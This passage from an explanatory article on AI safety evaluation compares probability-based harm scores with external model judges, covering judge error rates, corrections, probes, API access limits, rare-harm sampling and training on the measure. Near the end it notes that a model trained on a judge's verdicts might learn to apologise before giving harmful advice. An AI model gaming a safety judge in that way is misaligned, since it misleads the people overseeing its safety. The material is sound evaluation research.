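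A score can also rank models correctly while getting many individual responses wrong. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), GPT-4 rated 30.8%, 22.3%, 14.4% and 11.2% of the responses from four versions of a model as harmful. Native speakers of the six languages tested rated 56.7%, 38.3%, 30.5% and 25.6% as harmful. GPT-4 rated only about half as many responses harmful as the native speakers did, but it put the versions in the same order. Two rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching at random, so this match is not much evidence that GPT-4 ranks models correctly.

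The ranking fails if the judge's errors differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled responses to adversarial prompts. The judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the responses, and many performed close to chance. The average of several judges' scores did not correlate clearly with the human ratings.

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared harmfulness rankings made by people with those made by model judges. Three small open models responded to 984 prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt by harmfulness, giving 0 to any that were harmless, and three larger models did the same. The researchers compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures how much two rankings share at each depth and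 equals 1 if they are identical.

| Compared with | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | | 0.70 |

Although the judges came from three different developers, they agreed with each other much more than with the students. An evaluator who relied on agreement between judges would have been too confident. The judges also labelled fewer responses harmful than the students did. The smallest gap was between the students, who labelled 61% of one model's responses harmful, and Sonnet, which labelled 56%.

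Two experts then ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. Their overlap with the students was 0.66, compared with 0.44 to 0.57 for their overlap with the judges. Atil and colleagues conclude that the judges do not match people. The gap is clearest for GPT-4o and Llama. Sonnet's overlap with the students on these prompts was 0.67, about the same as the experts'. Each pair of students settled on one answer together, so the data don't show how often individual students disagreed or the highest overlap a judge could have reached.

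### Correcting a judge's rate

With enough human labels, an evaluator can correct the share of responses that a judge flags. They need the judge's true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, then:

observed rate = true-positive rate × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

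*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a judge flags 5% of responses and has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4%, the corrected rate of harmful responses is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 13 are harmful, and the judge flags 10 or 11 of them. It also flags about 39 of the 987 harmless ones, so nearly four in five of its flags are false alarms.

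The size of the correction depends heavily on the classifier. Ji and colleagues published error rates for several classifiers on PKU-SafeRLHF. The last column applies the formula to an invented case in which each classifier flags 10% of a model's responses.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | Below zero |
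| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% | About 82% |
| Ji and colleagues' own classifier | 94% | 7.7% | 2.7% |

The true rate can't be below zero, so a negative corrected rate means that the false-positive rate was different for the new responses, or that chance affected one of the estimates. Chance matters most when harm is rare. If the 4% false-positive rate in the first example was estimated from 200 harmless responses, the real one could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. At 2% the corrected rate is 3.8%, and at anything above 5% it is negative. Even with 2,000 harmless responses, the corrected rate could be from about zero to 2.3%.

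This problem arose in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which concerns recommendations of products that are not in a catalogue. One false-positive rate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the formula with a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling effort to shorten that interval.

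The formula also fails for judges that miss most of what they should detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI system for handling transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false-positive rate. The paper presents this range only as an illustration, because it measured the judge on kinds of defect, not individual cases. Its stronger point is that a judge's rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without human labels, since a judge that misses everything would also report 0%.

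Applying one set of error rates to several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The results of *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this is often false. It is safer to label some responses from every model. The evaluator can then start from the human rate in the labelled sample and adjust it by what the judge finds elsewhere:

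corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. If people label 3% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 5% of the sample and 6% of all responses, the corrected rate at λ = 1 is 3% + (6% − 5%) = 4%.

None of these methods corrects individual verdicts. The judge in the catalogue study was wrong about 24 items, or 12% of all the items it judged. Its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives mostly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points.

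### Recognising a harmful request and predicting the response

Researchers sometimes validate a score on labelled requests and then mistakenly treat it as a measure of the model's behaviour. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). Probes do not use output probabilities, but an evaluator can make the same mistake with any score taken from the model itself.

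In their main comparison, the probes detected harmful requests with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a pool of three safety classifiers. When the target was whether the model's response was unsafe, the probes scored 0.83 and the pool 0.84. In one of their examples, a user asks for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and Llama 3.1 8B refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives 0.998, and one trained to predict unsafe responses gives 0.069. Both scores are correct because the request is harmful and the refusal is safe.

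A score that only recognises harmful requests can seem to predict whether a model will respond unsafely. Suppose a model answers 500 harmless requests safely and gives unsafe answers to 50 of 500 harmful ones. The score ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, but its ranking within each group is random. An unsafe response then outranks all 500 responses to harmless requests and, on average, half of the 450 safe responses to harmful ones. The score's AUC is (500 + 225) / 950 = 0.76, even though it can't predict which harmful requests the model will answer unsafely. If the evaluator tests it on the harmful requests alone, the AUC drops to 0.5.

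Li and colleagues ran this stricter test on a new probe trained to predict unsafe responses. On Llama, the probe's AUC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests, so a model's internal state before it answers can contain information about whether the answer will be unsafe. The same test would suit scores based on refusal openings. *Prefix Probing* did well on labelled requests, but that doesn't show whether its scores predict which harmful requests a model will answer.

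### Labels that come from other models

The judges that produced the behavioural labels in *Latent Safety Probes* did not always agree. In a scenario where users press the model to agree with them, the average kappa among three judges was 0.44. The two general-purpose models agreed fairly well with each other (0.80), but Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with either (0.24 and 0.28). The same score could therefore perform very differently when tested against Llama Guard's labels than against the other judges' labels.

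*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong result with the same limitation. It computes the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measures how closely the activations of modified versions still point in that direction. Across 18 modified versions of three models, the resulting score had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that a version did not help with. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B judge decided which responses counted as help, and its labels also set the scale of the score. If the judge consistently mislabels some kinds of response, the score may share that error, and this test would not reveal it.

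The evidence is therefore a chain. The score agrees with a judge, and the judge agrees with people to some degree, perhaps because developers trained it on their labels. Agreement can weaken at each link. If the score's correlation with the judge is a and the judge's correlation with people is b, the score's correlation with people must lie between:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

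With a = 0.934 and a hypothetical b of 0.8, the range is 0.53 to 0.96. With both at 0.7, the range is about −0.02 to 1, so a score can have a correlation of 0.7 with a judge, and the judge 0.7 with people's ratings, even if the score has no correlation with those ratings. Narrowing the range requires comparing the score directly with human labels.

Even labels described as human may come partly from AI, like the joint human and AI labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Testing a score against human ratings is also circular if the score was calculated from them, as with Hosseini and colleagues' score, which divides perplexity by human harm ratings.

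### Tests for probability-based scores

Evaluators also need to test for the weaknesses of probability-based scores, starting with length bias. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes*, the length of Llama's response alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.995. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a Japanese model reduced length bias in their DPO data by excluding pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

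An evaluator can apply the same rule to test pairs, but the rule may be too loose for raw log-probabilities, where 50 extra tokens can decide the result. It helps to include as many pairs with a longer harmful response as pairs with a shorter one. The evaluator can also check how often the shorter response is the safer one. If always choosing the shorter response gives 80% accuracy, a score with 82% accuracy adds very little.

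Rewording a prompt shows whether a score depends on phrasing. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has 1,097 test items, each with four responses in different styles. For each response, Zhou and Li wrote a prompt that it suits best and two paraphrases of that prompt. They measured how often the four responses ranked in the same order for all three versions, and how often the right response in a pair got the better score.

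The DPO implicit reward from Tulu 3 8B was right on 55.4% of pairs, little better than guessing. A trained reward model from the same family reached 62.7%, and the best reward model 70.0%. Razin and colleagues also found implicit rewards to be weak. But the labels concern style, and even the items in the safety category use harmless prompts, so these figures don't directly measure how well the models judge harm. The same design could easily be applied to pairs of safe and harmful responses.

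Test pairs should also come from sources that the model has not seen in training. The contrasting-prompt score by Liu and colleagues, for example, did little better than chance on responses that the models had not written. Holding back random pairs from one dataset is not enough, because the same request can appear in both the training and test sets. This happened in the original data for *Latent Safety Probes*, where the prompts also contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. For their later study, Li and colleagues fixed the numbering and kept related requests in the same set.

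Finally, an evaluator can check whether a score separates models with a known difference, such as an ordinary chat model and an "uncensored" version trained not to refuse. A score that fails this test is not worth using, but passing it proves little. Three ordinary models and three uncensored ones form 15 pairs, 9 of which contain one of each kind. A score that separates the two kinds but is otherwise random ranks those 9 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 6, for a total of 12 out of 15, or 80%. Huang and colleagues report the same 12 out of 15 for their six Gemma versions, with a 95% interval for the rank correlation that runs from 0 to 1. A harder test would use models that people rate as slightly different.

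### Direct comparisons on the same labels

No published study appears to have tested a probability-based score and external judges against the same human ratings of how harmful several models' own responses are, though narrower comparisons exist.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labels on which of two responses is safer more often than their probability score did. They tested only one kind of score, two Llama 2 models and one old judge. Their comparison also tests whether the score can grade texts, not whether it can measure how harmful a model is.

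Hu, Piet and colleagues compared more methods in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), but on requests. They used the scores that Llama 2 7B gives to possible first tokens of its reply, before it converts them to probabilities. One method used only the score for "Cannot". Another, called MULI, combined the scores for many tokens, using weights learned from about 5,000 labelled requests. The table shows how many toxic requests in the ToxicChat dataset each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless requests.

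| Method | Toxic requests caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 95.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39% | 94.9% |
| "Cannot" alone | 34% | 94.6% |

The accuracies look similar because only 7% of the requests are toxic, so a method that never flagged anything would score 92.9%. The share of toxic requests caught shows the differences much better. The single refusal token did worse than both external classifiers, and MULI did far better than either. But MULI learned from the training part of the same dataset, which gave it an advantage over classifiers built for other policies. On a second dataset, OpenAI's service did about as well as MULI. The first token evidently contains a lot of information about the request, but extracting it took thousands of labels.

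The data that Atil and colleagues collected come close to supporting the missing comparison. Students ranked responses from three open models, and three external judges ranked the same responses. An evaluator could compute each model's probabilities for a separate set of labelled pairs and check whether the resulting scores put the models in the same order as the students did. But three models are too few to settle the question, so the study would need perhaps a dozen more.

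## What does each measure cost, and where can it be used?

An external judge needs only the text a model wrote, so it works on any model an evaluator can query. A probability-based score needs token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get from the strongest commercial models. When those probabilities are available, scoring a pair takes much less compute than generating and grading responses, but most of the saving disappears if the model reasons before it answers.

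### Access to probabilities

A forced choice requires the probabilities of a few candidate next tokens, while a whole-response score requires the probability of every token in a text the evaluator supplies.

An evaluator can get both from an open-weight model, because they run it themselves and can read every number it computes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* relies on this access to compute the probability one model assigns to another model's responses. Computing implicit rewards also requires access to the reference model.

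Commercial interfaces give much less access to a model's probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. It lists no option for getting the log-probabilities of a response the evaluator supplies. Twenty alternatives are enough for most forced choices, but a very improbable answer letter can fall outside the list, and the evaluator then knows only that it was less probable than the tokens listed.

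Reasoning further restricts access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability options whenever reasoning is on. Developers can't turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models can't be scored from log-probabilities. They can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a forced choice then measures the model in a mode many users never use.

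Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores the log-probability options and always leaves the log-probability field of the response empty. It gives no error message, so a script written for OpenAI's models would run normally but collect no log-probabilities.

Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still lists log-probability options but not the models that support them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the options worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. Someone replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users described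 requests that had stopped working that day. An evaluator who plans to score successive versions of a model can therefore lose access to log-probabilities partway through.

Partial access can also be unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.2 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but that asking for two or more alternatives, as a forced choice requires, caused a server error.

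The same interfaces provide judges' scores more readily than probabilities. OpenAI's can run a moderation model on both the request and the response, and Google's returns safety ratings by category of harm. These ratings follow the provider's policy, so they may not match the evaluator's definition of harm. The restrictions on probabilities mainly affect outsiders, since the companies can read all the probabilities of their own models.

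### The cost of a pair and the cost of a rare event

Scoring a supplied response takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the text), because the model can compute all the token probabilities at once. Writing a 400-token response takes about 400 passes, one after another. A test with 500 pairs therefore needs 1,000 forward passes, or 2,000 if the formula also uses a reference model. Collecting and labelling the pairs takes the most work, but an evaluator can reuse them for every model.

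Sampling becomes expensive when harm is rare. If a model responds harmfully to a request with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response in n samples is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000, this reaches 95% at about 30,000 samples. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by p.

Seeing the behaviour once takes far fewer samples than measuring how often it occurs. If 3 of 30,000 responses are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 29 in 100,000. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the rate would take about 25 harmful responses, or about 250,000 samples at the observed rate.

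OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a request has 100 tokens and each response has 500, including any reasoning, then sampling 30,000 responses to that request costs $780. Judging them with a model at the same prices adds $375, if each verdict takes 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens. Doing this for all 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark would cost about $360,000.

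Drawing more samples won't help if the interface never produces the behaviour. For recent Claude models, Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any top_p value other than 0.99. At that value, the model chooses each token only from the most probable ones, which together make up 99% of the probability, so a harmful response that begins with a less probable token will never appear. The samples match what users of this interface would see, but the same model might behave differently through another one.

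### Estimating a rare rate with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and give each harmful response a weight that reflects how much less often the original model would write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [ P_original(response) / P_unsafe(response) ] × h(response)

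Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 if a judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version writes harmful responses 40% of the time, and each is 4,000 times less probable under the original model. About 200 of 500 samples would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/4,000. The estimate is 200 / 4,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably contain no harmful responses.

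To make the unsafe version, the researchers add a vector to the model's activations, computed from the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. If they add too much of it, the model writes harmful text that the original would almost never produce, and a few samples with large weights dominate the estimate. They therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching over a tenth of the requests.

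With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The agreement is hardest to check for the rarest behaviour, because the ordinary estimates are imprecise there. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

The rates also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Phi-4 gave harmful answers to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million times. When another model reworded the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the rate rose to 19%. An evaluator therefore has to estimate rates for many wordings, and can use them to predict the worst case among n new requests. If F(t) is the share of requests with a harmful rate of at most t, then:

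P(at least one rate above t) = 1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 99.9% of requests have a harmful rate of at most 1%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds that rate. In 2025, Jones and colleagues based forecasts of this kind on the probability of one fixed harmful output, because sampling took too much computation. Importance sampling instead estimates the total probability of all the responses a judge would call harmful.

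The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It also needs a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, the measured rate will be about 11 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the compute needed to estimate how often the judge would flag the model, but the estimate still includes the judge's false flags.

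### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a reasoning text before their answer, and the same request can lead to different reasoning each time. The probability of an answer a to request q is therefore a sum over every reasoning text r that the model could write:

P(a|q) = Σ P(r|q) × P(a|q, r)

No one can compute this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and reasoning can run to thousands. An evaluator has to sample reasoning texts from the model, read the answer's probability after each, and average the probabilities.

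The evaluator has to average the probabilities, because averaging the log-probabilities can almost hide reasoning that led to the harmful choice. Suppose the model gives the harmful letter in a forced choice probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.98 after three sampled texts. The average probability is 0.33, but averaging the log-probabilities and converting back would give about 0.01.

This removes most of the compute savings. After reasoning, a model usually strongly favors one answer, as Bai and colleagues found when they let their feedback model reason, so most of the sampled probabilities will be close to 0 or 1. Averaging them is little better than counting how often the model gives each answer. If only one reasoning text in 10,000 leads to harm, the evaluator again needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing one such text.

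The evaluator could skip the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section and reading the answer's probability right after it. This measures how likely the model is to give that answer without reasoning, which is only one term of the sum. It's a fair test of a model that people use with reasoning turned off. But a model that always reasons would hardly ever answer this way, and reasoning could make its answer either safer or more harmful.

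Outsiders may not see the reasoning. Anthropic's compatibility layer omits it, and the company's main interface can return a summary instead. An evaluator can't compute P(a|q, r) from a summary, because the answer's probability depends on the exact reasoning text. A judge can still grade the answer alone, because every response from a reasoning model already follows one sampled reasoning text.

Importance sampling could in principle cover reasoning models if the weight used the probability of the reasoning and answer together. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the formula but does not test it. The weight would be a product of probability ratios over perhaps thousands of tokens, so it could vary enormously between samples and make the estimate unreliable.

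### Training on the measure

Developers can also use a probability-based score to limit the damage that further training does to safety. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this by tracking how much log-probability each safe response loses relative to a reference model:

loss on one prompt = log P_reference(safe response) − log P_trained(safe response)

Many existing methods control only the average loss, which can hide serious regressions. Suppose that, across 100 safety prompts, training raises the log-probability of the safe response by 1 on 90 prompts and lowers it by 6 on the other 10. The average rises by 0.3, even though 10 safe responses have become about 400 times less probable.

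Entesari and Fazlyab therefore set a chance constraint, which limits the share of prompts whose loss exceeds a threshold. In their main experiments, no more than 5% of prompts may have a loss above 0.1. The invented model would fail because 10% of its prompts have a loss above 0.1. At each training step, the program checks whether the planned update would push the model past the limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction that prevents it.

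A count of prompts changes in jumps, which gives training no direction to follow, so they replace it with a smooth upper bound. For each prompt, the bound is:

max(1 + 10 × (loss − 0.1), 0)

This simplifies to 10 times the loss, or zero if the safe response became more probable. The average of these values must stay at or below 0.05, so with these settings the constraint limits the average loss to 0.005. This is much stricter than a limit on an ordinary average because gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. If only one prompt in 100 got worse, a loss of more than 0.5 on it would break the limit.

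Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models. They first trained each model on 5,000 responses labelled safe in BeaverTails, then on 1,000 examples, half harmful and half from an ordinary task. The models then answered 700 new harmful requests, and a separate safety classifier graded the answers. The table shows the share of answers the classifier flagged as harmful when the ordinary task was judging the sentiment of sentences.

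| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary training on the mixed data | After constrained training on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

As intended, the constraint kept each model about as safe as it had been before training on the mixed data. But by the classifier's measure, safety training had already made two of the three models less safe, and the constraint preserved that too. Llama's harmful rate was at least 77% even though the constraint kept the safe responses probable. The classifier may have misread the new style of answer, or training on safe responses may have made those two models more willing to engage with harmful requests.

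The classifier's scores showed this. After constrained training, few large losses on the safety prompts would show only that the training had worked as designed. A good score is evidence about a model because it could have been bad, and training on the score makes a bad result much less likely. Testing on new prompts makes the score somewhat more informative, but the model may still have learned to favour a particular style of safe response without becoming less likely to write harmful ones. The classifier was not fully independent, since it and the safe responses came from the same BeaverTails project and probably reflect similar ideas of harm.

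Judges have the same problem when developers use their verdicts as rewards, because training then favours whatever the judge scores well, including responses it scores well by mistake. Most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested preferred responses with an added apology, so a model trained on their verdicts might learn to apologise before giving harmful advice. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying their constraint to a reward model's scores for the trained model's own responses. That would bring the training closer to the model's actual behaviour, but the reward model would no longer be an independent check.

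A developer can keep a second judge, preferably from a different company, out of training. If the share of responses rated harmful falls from 20% to 2% with the training judge but only from 20% to 12% with the second judge, much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the first judge's errors.

### Combining the two

An evaluator can also merge an external judge's score with one from the model itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, use a weighted sum to decide whether a response is harmful:

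combined score = w × classifier's harm probability + (1 − w) × model's probability of "Harmful"

For the second part, the model reads the response and chooses between "(A) Harmless" and "(B) Harmful", and the program records the model's probability for B. This step grades a finished text, so the method combines two judges, one of which is the model under study.

The weighted sum helps when the classifier and the model make different mistakes. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.9 and the model scores at 0.3 gets 0.6, so it is still flagged. If both give 0.1 to harmful instructions disguised as a story, the combined score is 0.1 whatever the weights, and the instructions are missed.

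Even flagging every response that either the classifier or the model flags can't fix errors that both make. Shared errors are likely when the two learned from similar data. An evaluator can check for them by counting the responses that people labelled harmful but neither flagged.

The sum also hides disagreement between the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, as do two scores of 0.5, but the first pair shows a clear conflict that a person should review. Publishing both scores would keep such conflicts visible.

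SafeLLM edits the model's parameters to suppress harmful content only when the combined score exceeds the threshold, so harmful responses that both judges miss never trigger a correction. The edits also change the model that supplies half of the next score, so a falling score could partly reflect a change in how the model scores responses.

### Practical differences

| | Probability-based score | External judge |
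|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator needs | Labelled options or pairs, and token probabilities | The model's responses, and a rubric or classifier |
| Commercial models in late 2026 | Forced choices on some models with reasoning off | Any model the evaluator can query |
| Open-weight models | Every formula, if any reference model is available | Yes |
| Cost | One forward pass per supplied response | One generated response and one verdict per sample |
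| Harm at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | No sampling, but no estimate of the rate | About 30,000 samples to see it once, far fewer with importance sampling |
| Models that reason first | An average over many sampled reasoning texts | No extra step |
| After training on the measure | No longer independent evidence | No longer independent evidence |
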